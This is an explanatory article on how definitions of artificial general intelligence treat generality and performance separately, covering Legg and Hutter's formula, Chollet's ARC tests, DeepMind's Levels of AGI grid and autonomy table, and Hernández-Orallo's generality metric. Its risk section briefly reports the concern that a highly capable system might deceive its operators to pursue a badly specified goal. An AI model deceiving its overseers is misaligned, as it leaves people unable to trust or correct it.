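# Separating generality from performance in definitions of artificial general intelligence

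## Measuring intelligence with one number or with two

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which does one task or a small family of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow because it only played chess. AlphaFold is also narrow. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and does so better than any human scientist, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are more general because the same model can write an essay, translate it and fix a computer program.

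The contrast between narrow and general AI involves two properties. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a set standard. Performance, or depth, is how well it does a given task, usually compared with people. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) treats the level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality, and gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. People often picture progress in AI as a ladder from simple programs through human-level AI to superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks), but a ladder can show only one property.

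### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, who warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could start an arms race. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which sets out Google DeepMind's grid of performance against generality, quotes his definition. It covers systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The definition requires both performance, roughly expressed as speed and complexity, and breadth, expressed as "essentially any phase."

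The term spread separately from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel gives this account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, though Morris and colleagues give the date as 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

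The editors rejected the rival term "strong AI" partly because the opposite of strong is weak, and Deep Blue was not weak at chess. They also rejected it because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel concedes that no real system is literally "general", since any system will be better at some problems than at others. He also says he once gave a formal definition of "generality of intelligence" that separates it from "degree of intelligence".

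Everyday usage has not separated generality from performance. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI years earlier, to the first large language models, because he thinks the term requires only generality. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can attempt mathematics or code but is not reliably correct is broad but does not perform well enough. Because the two sides define AGI differently, they could agree on every fact about those early models and still disagree about when AGI arrived.

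### Two students with the same average

A single average score doesn't show how evenly someone performs across subjects. In an invented example, Anna and Ben take exams in the same ten subjects. Anna scores 60% in every one, while Ben averages the same 60% by scoring 100% in six and 0% in the other four.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Best subject | 60% | 100% |
| Subjects at 50% or better | 10 | 6 |
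| Subjects at 70% or better | 0 | 6 |

They get the same score on a single scale, but nobody who needed a translator, or a person to run a small office alone, would think them interchangeable.

The last two rows of the table show that breadth depends on the pass mark. Anna has greater breadth than Ben when the pass mark is 50%, but less when it is 70%. A second number does help, but someone has to choose a standard before breadth can be measured, which is why the definition of generality above includes one.

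The average also depends on how much weight the school chooses to give each subject. If it gives double weight to one of Ben's good subjects, his average rises to about 64%. If it gives double weight to one of his zeros instead, his average drops to about 55%. Anna's average stays at 60% either way. The more uneven a student's scores are, the more the average depends on the weights.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

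The best-known formal proposal for a single scale, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), has to assign a weight to every possible task. Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence and drew out a common core: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their setup an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins fall, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins it may not be, and an intelligent player would notice after a while and change policy. Almost any test or task fits this mold. The universal intelligence of an agent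 is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, in the form of a rule that gives the probability of each next action from the whole history so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward from the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
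- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, which intelligence tests mark as correct, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights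 are meant to reward agents that expect simple patterns, so such an agent should do well on average.

Performance enters the formula through V and breadth through the number of environments in which V is well above zero, but the sum merges them. For example, two agents might earn rewards only in the same four environments, each with a complexity of 3 bits and therefore a weight of 1/8. The first agent collects a reward of 0.25 in all four, for a score of 4 × 1/8 × 0.25 = 0.125. The second collects the full reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in the other three, for a score of 1/8 × 1 = 0.125. As with Anna and Ben, Υ does not distinguish the broad agent from the narrow one.

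When environments differ in complexity, the weights favor agents that cope with many simple ones. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a small weight. Since Deep Blue earns little elsewhere, its universal intelligence is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. This learner picks the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. Legg and Hutter consider the ranking reasonable because they aimed to measure general intelligence. But it means that high performance in one hard field adds little to an agent's score, even though such performance might matter a great deal to the rest of the world.

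They count the single scale as a merit because it allows direct comparison between any two agents, from a random one up to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. An IQ only ranks a person against some group, and the group would keep changing if its members were machines. But nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Υ is a definition and not a usable test. The choice of weights is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for the measure, and without that appeal, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity is one weighting among many.

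Another limitation, which Legg and Hutter themselves describe, is that complexity is not the same as difficulty. A very complex environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does. A measure built on difficulty would sort tasks quite differently, and José Hernández-Orallo's separate measures of capability and generality start from difficulty.

### The general factor

People sometimes bring psychology's "general factor" into arguments about AI as though it measured breadth. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, g, accounts for the pattern. Psychologists extract it by factor analysis, a statistical method that takes many people's scores on many tests and looks for a small number of underlying quantities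 that would produce the observed correlations. The method needs many people because a correlation between mathematics and history exists only across a group, and Anna's ten scores alone can't provide one. The strength of the general factor therefore describes a whole school rather than a pupil. It could be weak or absent if every pupil were like Ben but with a different six good subjects, and it would be large if strong pupils were strong at everything. Psychologists can estimate where one pupil stands on g, but the estimate is a weighted total of that pupil's scores, so it measures level and not spread. If all ten subjects carry the same weight, Anna and Ben get the same estimate.

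A strong g also doesn't show that the people in the group are general in any absolute sense. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, draws an analogy with physical fitness. If a crowd of people are tested on a sprint, a marathon, a swim and some basketball throws, their results will correlate, producing a "physical g". Yet even the fittest of them could not survive on the surface of Venus. The tests included only things human bodies can do, just as intelligence tests include only problems human minds can handle. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is highly specialized. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and argues for measuring machines against the range of tasks that people face.

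### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's deeper complaint applies to Anna's and Ben's exam results as much as to Υ. All of these measure skill, and a developer can increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI trained Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

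We can usually infer a person's intelligence from their skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would be useful for other things too. This inference fails for machines, so Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If a third student, Carla, matched Anna's 60% in all ten subjects after one month of study instead of five years, the two would have identical profiles of breadth and performance, but Chollet would call Carla more intelligent.

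Chollet gives "general" another meaning. He describes a spectrum of systems. Those at the low end handle new examples of a familiar task, those in the middle cope with unforeseen situations within one broad activity such as driving, and those at the high end take on entirely new kinds of task. He reserves "generality" for the high end, within the range of human experience. A system trained on thousands of tasks could be broad in the ordinary sense and still sit low on this spectrum.

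The idea is hard to turn into a number. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) object in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* that Chollet's framework has no quantitative measure of how far a task lies from a system's experience. They measure this distance by comparing programs that solve the new task with programs from training, then use the result to calculate another single score. Chollet's practical answer was ARC, a set of visual puzzles. The ARC Prize foundation now runs its successors, the latest of which, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small games with no stated rules or goal. The score compares the number of actions a system uses with the number people need when they first meet the game, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

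The best verified score on the test's semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and AGI Society reports 99.9% for the same model with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. AI can now work out unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI. This seems right, because the games are a single family of tasks and learning them quickly may not carry over to other tasks.

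### What a forecast of danger refers to

Warnings about AI often describe a danger that begins when machines reach a certain level. In an early and influential warning from 1964, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in jefftk, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). He argued that such a machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

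Good's definition requires superhuman performance over the full breadth of human thought, but his argument for an intelligence explosion requires only excellence at designing machines. A system that excelled at that would set off the explosion even if it were hopeless at law, poetry and cookery, so Ben could qualify despite his four zeros. A different danger might require a machine that can manage a long project alone and do every part of it tolerably, which is closer to Anna's profile. Forecasters who expect danger at "human-level AI" or "AGI" may have either kind of machine in mind, or one that is both broad and excellent, and the three need not arrive at similar dates. A forecast based on a single "level of intelligence" therefore leaves unclear which of the two quantities has to rise, and how far, before it comes true.

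## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The best-known scheme for rating generality and performance separately comes from Google DeepMind. Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues there, including Shane Legg, posted it as "Levels of AGI" in November 2023, published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. They modeled it on the levels of driving automation, which run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car does. Those levels gave engineers and lawmakers a common way to talk about self-driving cars. Morris and her colleagues wanted the same for AGI, so that people could compare models, assess risks and tell how much progress remained.

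### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas, and several of their principles are meant to correct faults they found in those definitions. They set aside the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, because in practice it often shows how easily people are fooled. OpenAI's charter defines an AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Economic value provides a measure of performance, but artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and law or custom may keep a system out of a job it could do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks, including understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Passing all five would not clearly make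 a system an AGI, though failing some of them might mean it is not one.

They concluded that a definition of AGI should follow six principles:

1. Judge a system by what it can do, whatever goes on inside it. An AGI need not think as people do or be conscious.
2. Consider both generality and performance.
3. Count cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills make a system more general, but AGI does not require them.
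4. Ask what a system could do, even if nobody has put it to that use.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even when these are hard to score. Morris and colleagues call this ecological validity.
6. Describe the stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

### The grid

Each row of the grid is a level of performance. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

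| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | The 2023 chatbots and their models: ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; the best 2023 language models on short essays and simple code | Not yet achieved |
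| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional ("Virtuoso" before the 2025 revision) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence (ASI): not yet achieved |

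A system at the 90th percentile does a task at least as well as 90% of adults with the relevant skill. SHRDLU was an early program that moved blocks around a simulated table in response to typed instructions. Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, counts as general but not as AI because people do the work. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, AlphaZero taught itself Go, chess and shogi, and Stockfish plays chess.

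Narrow systems fill every row, while general AI occupies only Emerging, the lowest AI row. A single scale would require ranking AlphaFold against ChatGPT. The grid avoids this by placing them in separate columns, with AlphaFold four rows higher. One model can also appear in two cells. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging across the full range of tasks. Morris and colleagues expected this unevenness and suggested that developers document each model's mix of levels.

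Rival definitions of AGI also correspond to different levels in the general column. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued in 2023 that the best language models of the time were already AGI, was in effect using the term for the Emerging level. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, matches Competent. The definition in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional. Morris and colleagues think that Competent best matches most earlier uses of the term, and that reaching it may bring rapid social change.

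A system's performance level can depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but they don't rate it higher because it sometimes draws hands with the wrong number of fingers. In practice, they say, it may be only Competent, since most users can't write prompts that get the best out of it. They want benchmarks that reflect what ordinary users get. This is hard to reconcile with their principle of rating what a system could do, because there are prompts that get Expert performance from DALL-E 2, even if most people don't know them.

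Performance and generality are not entirely separate at the top of the grid. A machine that could decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals would outperform every human at those tasks, because no human can do them. A Superhuman general system might therefore perform a wider range of tasks than a system on any lower row.

### How many tasks make a system general

To place a system in the general column, an evaluator needs a list of tasks, the share of them the system must pass at a given level, and a decision about whether any are compulsory. Morris and colleagues supply none of these, saying that the job is too complex and needs too many points of view for one paper. They offer the grid as a description of what a future benchmark should measure. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* raised the same gap with Morris,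 who replied that choosing the right tasks is "an active area of research".

The missing share matters a great deal for a system whose performance is uneven. A hypothetical system might perform at the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of the tasks, at the 60th percentile on another 30%, and at the 20th percentile on the last 10%.

| Share of tasks the system must pass | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
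| Half | Expert | It reaches the 90th percentile on 60% of tasks |
| 90% | Competent | It reaches the 50th percentile on 90% of tasks |
| All | Emerging | On the last 10% it is below the 50th percentile |

(The last row assumes that the 20th percentile of skilled adults is at least as good as an unskilled person.)

The system is the same in all three rows, but its rating ranges from one level below Exceptional down to the level that includes the 2023 chatbots.

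Morris and colleagues give some support to all three rules. They write that, for practical purposes, a system can count as general at a given level if it passes "the majority" of a benchmark at that level. They also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. And they say that one can show a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately, which, read strictly, means an AGI must pass every task.

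If some tasks are compulsory, a system could perform enough tasks at a given level and still miss that rating. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality. If a Competent AGI must be a Competent learner, and learning is among the hypothetical system's weakest 10% of tasks, the system rates as Emerging, even if Competent performance on half the tasks would otherwise be enough.

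The choice of tasks matters as much as the share a system must pass. If the list has 100 tasks and the rule requires 90%, the invented system qualifies as Competent by passing exactly 90 at that level. If a tester then adds one more task of the kind it does badly, it passes 90 out of 101, or 89%, and drops to Emerging. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, so a system could lose its rating without having changed. A system like Anna, the student with 60% in every subject, would get the same rating under any of these rules. The more uneven a system's performance is, the more its rating depends on these choices, which nobody has made yet.

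### The human comparison group

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who can write English. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd defends this choice by pointing out that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than randomly selected people.

"Skilled" can cover a wide or a narrow group. A program might translate from Polish into Portuguese better than 90% of the people who speak both languages, but better than only 40% of professional translators. It would rate as Expert against the wider group and fall short of Competent against the professionals. Scientific American noted that the framework includes no method for establishing how well the comparison group performs. The Emerging level also uses a different group, unskilled people, so moving from Emerging to Competent changes both the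 comparison group and how well a system must perform relative to it.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans an AI system is compared with may use tools, including AI tools. They suggest that the answer may depend on the task, and that whether a self-driving car is safe enough should be judged against a driver with modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, an AI system that writes code would be compared with programmers who use coding assistants. The median programmer would then improve whenever the assistants did, and an AI system that stayed the same would fall to a lower percentile.

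Competent AGI is also a much higher standard than "as capable as an ordinary person", because the comparison is with adults skilled at each task. If the standard were applied strictly, no human would meet it, since nobody is as good as the median practicing lawyer, doctor, programmer and translator all at once.

### Where current models stand

The September 2025 revision still lists Competent AGI as not achieved, and the group behind it does not appear to have published a new rating of AI systems in 2026. Two of its members, Legg and Allan Dafoe, did help write *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a longer work on what comes after AGI. *From AGI to ASI* treats AGI as still ahead, perhaps a decade away or less. It cites the earlier levels but organizes its argument around a single continuum of machine intelligence, which ends in a theoretical optimum that it calls Universal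 AI. Marcus Hutter, Legg's co-author on universal intelligence, is also a co-author of this paper.

Their list of what AI had already done contrasts sharply with that judgment. It includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, with draft patches. On some of these problems AI did what no human had managed, which is the standard for the Superhuman row. A system can still be rated low across the whole range of tasks if it is poor at enough other things, but a single cell doesn't show how far apart its best and worst results are.

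Legg came closest to placing a current model on the levels in September 2026, in comments to the *Financial Times* that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He rejected claims that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He also thought Astra fell short of OpenAI's own definition, but that definition fits the Exceptional row, so a model could miss it and still be Competent or even Expert.

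If "minimal AGI" in the forecast means roughly what Legg's older definition meant, he would still leave the Competent cell empty. But nobody outside DeepMind can check this without a list of tasks and the share of them a system must pass. The same report gives DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which is close to requiring a system to pass every task. DeepMind has since begun to supply the missing details with a set of cognitive tests, published in 2026.

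### More than two columns

The grid has six rows but only two columns, so a system is either narrow or general. A model that could do a third of all office work would have to go in the same column as AlphaFold or the same column as a complete AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that regulators need to know the degree to forecast a system's impact. Above a null level, G.0, for systems that can do no task in any domain, they propose five levels:

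- G.1, single specialty: the system masters one task, such as one game, and can't transfer its ability even to closely related domains.
- G.2, task domain mastery: it masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3, multiple task domain mastery: it works across domains that call for different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity.
- G.4, majority task domain mastery: it works across most domains of human cognitive work.
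- G.5, fully general: it can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited human control, by their generality, autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Efficacy is how much a system can affect its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. They rate each property from 0 to 5 and work out four profiles.

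| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo's car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy because it drives without a human on real streets, where mistakes can be irreversible. It is less general than a chatbot, however. A profile also changes when developers give the same model new tools, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing systems for each deployment.

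The four-number scheme improves on how the Levels of AGI table treats generality, but it drops the table's performance levels. None of the four numbers measures how well a system does a task compared with people. The scheme refers to performance only in words such as "master" and "successfully", without specifying a percentile, and AlphaGo's profile does not show that it beat the best players in the world. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same generality score, even though the later model was considerably better at many of the same tasks.

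The two schemes work better together, in a table with the five levels of generality as columns and DeepMind's levels of performance as rows. The hypothetical system described earlier would be Expert across a majority of tasks, Competent across a larger majority and Emerging across all of them, assuming that domains divide in the same proportions as tasks. An evaluator could report all three results instead of picking one, though someone would still have to choose the domains.

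Extra columns would also help with the complaint that the grid is really a ladder. Fortune (2024) set DeepMind's levels beside OpenAI's five tiers and called them a different "ladder of AI progress". That is fair for general systems, because their column runs in one sequence from Emerging AGI to ASI, and the principle of describing stages on the way to AGI encourages people to read it that way. The narrow column does keep a superhuman chess program from looking close to superintelligence. But if a system must pass every task, a model that is mediocre at everything and a model that is brilliant at nine tasks in ten can both rate Emerging, much as Anna and Ben had the same average.

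### Autonomy as a separate choice

Morris and colleagues put autonomy, or how far a system acts without human direction, in a table separate from the grid. The table's six levels describe how people and AI divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI likely to make it workable | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | Those that exist already |
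| 1. Tool | A human controls the task and automates small parts | Translating a sign with an app | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a human asks | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
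| 4. Expert | AI leads and a human gives guidance | Using AI to advance science | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, a society-wide loss of purpose |
| 5. Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Autonomous personal assistants | Exceptional AGI, ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but designers and users decide how much to allow. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a person may still need to drive by hand when learning or when a storm has made the car's sensors fail. A developer could likewise build an AGI and use it only as a tool. The driverless car also shows that autonomy doesn't require generality, since Morris and colleagues would class it as narrow AI at Level 4 or 5.

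*Levels of AGI* predicts that some forms of human-AI interaction will be practical at lower performance levels with general systems than with narrow ones. For example, an Emerging AGI may be good enough to serve as a consultant, while a narrow system would have to be Expert, because a general system that is weak overall may be much stronger at the particular tasks people give it. The paper also suggests that systems may need metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask for help, to serve as collaborators or in more autonomous roles.

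"Levels of AGI" describes the agent level on the assumption that the AI acts in line with human wishes without constant oversight and consults people when it should. This makes good behavior part of the definition of full autonomy. A careless company could give the same freedom to a system that does neither, and the table has no obvious place for that case, which is arguably the most important one for safety.

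Autonomy may also be arriving earlier than the table implies. Morris and colleagues tied full autonomy to Exceptional AGI or ASI and listed autonomous personal assistants as not yet possible. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026, AI could autonomously find security flaws, confirm them and draft fixes. This is only one kind of work, not full autonomy in general, but it goes well beyond answering questions. People are already delegating whole projects to systems that Legg does not regard as AGI.

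### Which levels bring which risks

Morris and colleagues intended the grid to help assess risk, and they match some dangers to levels. They think the risks from every kind of narrow AI, and from AGI below the Expert level, come mostly from what people do with the system, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI they expect economic disruption, as machines become good enough to replace workers in one industry after another. Some risks should shrink at that level because the system makes fewer mistakes. They place most concerns about existential risk at the top two general levels, Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal.

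International relations could also become unstable if AI moves through the levels faster than regulation or diplomacy can adjust. For example, the first country with ASI might gain a large military advantage.

"Levels of AGI" also warns that danger can depend on the order in which a system acquires its skills. Strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system that has not yet developed strong ethical reasoning. This warning is hard to reconcile with assigning risks neatly to rows. The overall level does not show which tasks a system is good at, so two Emerging systems could differ greatly in how much they would help someone make a poison. To assess that risk, an evaluator needs the separate scores for chemistry and judgment.

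Morris and colleagues lean toward including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in an AGI benchmark, because most of them also have good uses. They would run the tests in isolated environments. But a public benchmark would give malicious developers a target to optimize for, a problem that Morris and colleagues leave to further research.

### An audit of the definition

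A definition that is useful for discussion may still be too loose for a law or a contract. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines whether independent evaluators could use leading definitions of AGI as public standards to settle whether a particular system qualifies. The June 2026 audit scores each definition low, partial or high on five criteria.

| Definition of AGI | Gives a usable test | Requires breadth | Explicit about autonomy | Specifies the comparison | Stable over time |
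|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming humans on most cognitive tasks (a composite of common claims) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency at acquiring skills | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

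DeepMind's grid is the only one that scores high on autonomy, because it has a separate table for it. It loses points because "Levels of AGI" describes a benchmark without supplying one, the link between human percentiles and levels is not fully specified, and no set procedure governs revisions. Renaming "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" in 2025 was harmless because the threshold stayed at the 99th percentile, but DeepMind could have moved the threshold in the same way.

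The audit also records who controls each definition. Google DeepMind wrote the grid and used it to rate its own models and its competitors', and no outside body certifies the ratings or hears appeals. Aguilera Briones stresses that this does not show that the ratings are biased.

One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that the method still needs independent testing. The grid's high score for breadth looks generous, because the audit's rules allow only a partial rating if evaluators can choose or adjust the tasks when they apply a definition. The grid has no fixed set of tasks, so evaluators would have to choose them.

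### Whether AGI should be the goal

Some people think AGI is the wrong thing to aim for, however it is defined. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. Another is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off important engineering, scientific or social decisions. They count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle and its success with data it has never seen. Each meaning leads research in a different direction, and in most papers researchers never specify which one they intend.

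Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also accept that agreed levels could make the values behind a standard explicit if society tied each level to specific risks. But they still reject AGI as a unifying goal. They think the field would do better with many specific goals, and that the term has attracted so much hype that careful definitions can't fix it. They suggest that if researchers want one overarching aim, it should be to support and benefit people.

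This objection concerns what researchers should pursue, so it doesn't rule out using the grid to describe systems. Someone who thinks AGI is a poor goal may still want to know how broad a system is and how well it performs. The charge of generality debt is harder to answer, because every rating in the grid's general column depends on a choice of tasks that Morris and colleagues put off. They waited because they wanted many organizations and disciplines to take part in the choice. Until someone makes it, two careful evaluators can agree on all of a model's scores and still put it in different rows.

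## Hernández-Orallo's separate measures of capability and generality

An evaluator who uses DeepMind's grid has to decide what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, has developed a definition that avoids this decision but needs a difficulty rating for every task. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent as fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty. That level can be low, so an assistant that could do many things, all of them simple, would be general without being very capable.

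In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) argue that generality depends on how difficult the problems a system fails are. They use the example of a pocket calculator, which people consider general at multiplication even though it fails on hard problems with more digits than it can hold. People would not consider a calculator general if it could only multiply even numbers, because it would also fail on easy problems such as 3 × 5.

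### Sorting results by difficulty

A simpler measure of one agent's evenness would be the variance of its scores, which is low when the scores are close together. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use an invented example to show the problem with this measure. Two agents attempt six tasks of four pass-or-fail questions each, and both answer 15 of the 24 questions correctly. The steady agent scores 50% or 75% on every task. The uneven agent scores 100% on three tasks, 75% on one and 0% on the other two. The variances are 0.016 for the steady agent and 0.203 for the uneven one, so by this measure the steady agent looks more general.

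Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses this judgment. The uneven agent gets the easy questions right and fails on the hard ones. The steady agent does about equally well at every difficulty, because it fails every question from one domain, including the easy ones. The variance did not show this because the questions from that domain were scattered across the six tasks. Grouping the same questions differently would give different variances. Without grouping, the variance of pass-or-fail results depends only on the average, so it is the same for both agents.

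An agent characteristic curve plots an agent's success rate against task difficulty. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) contains an early version called the "agent response curve". For most agents, the curve starts high and falls as tasks get harder. Capability depends on the area under the curve, and generality depends on how sharply the curve falls.

### The formulas

The definitions use five quantities:

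- ψ(h) is the agent's average success on tasks of difficulty h, a number between 0 and 1.
- Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh is capability, the area under the curve.
- M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh is the first moment, which counts each success in proportion to its difficulty.
- S = √(2M − Ψ²) is the spread.
- Γ = 1/S is generality.

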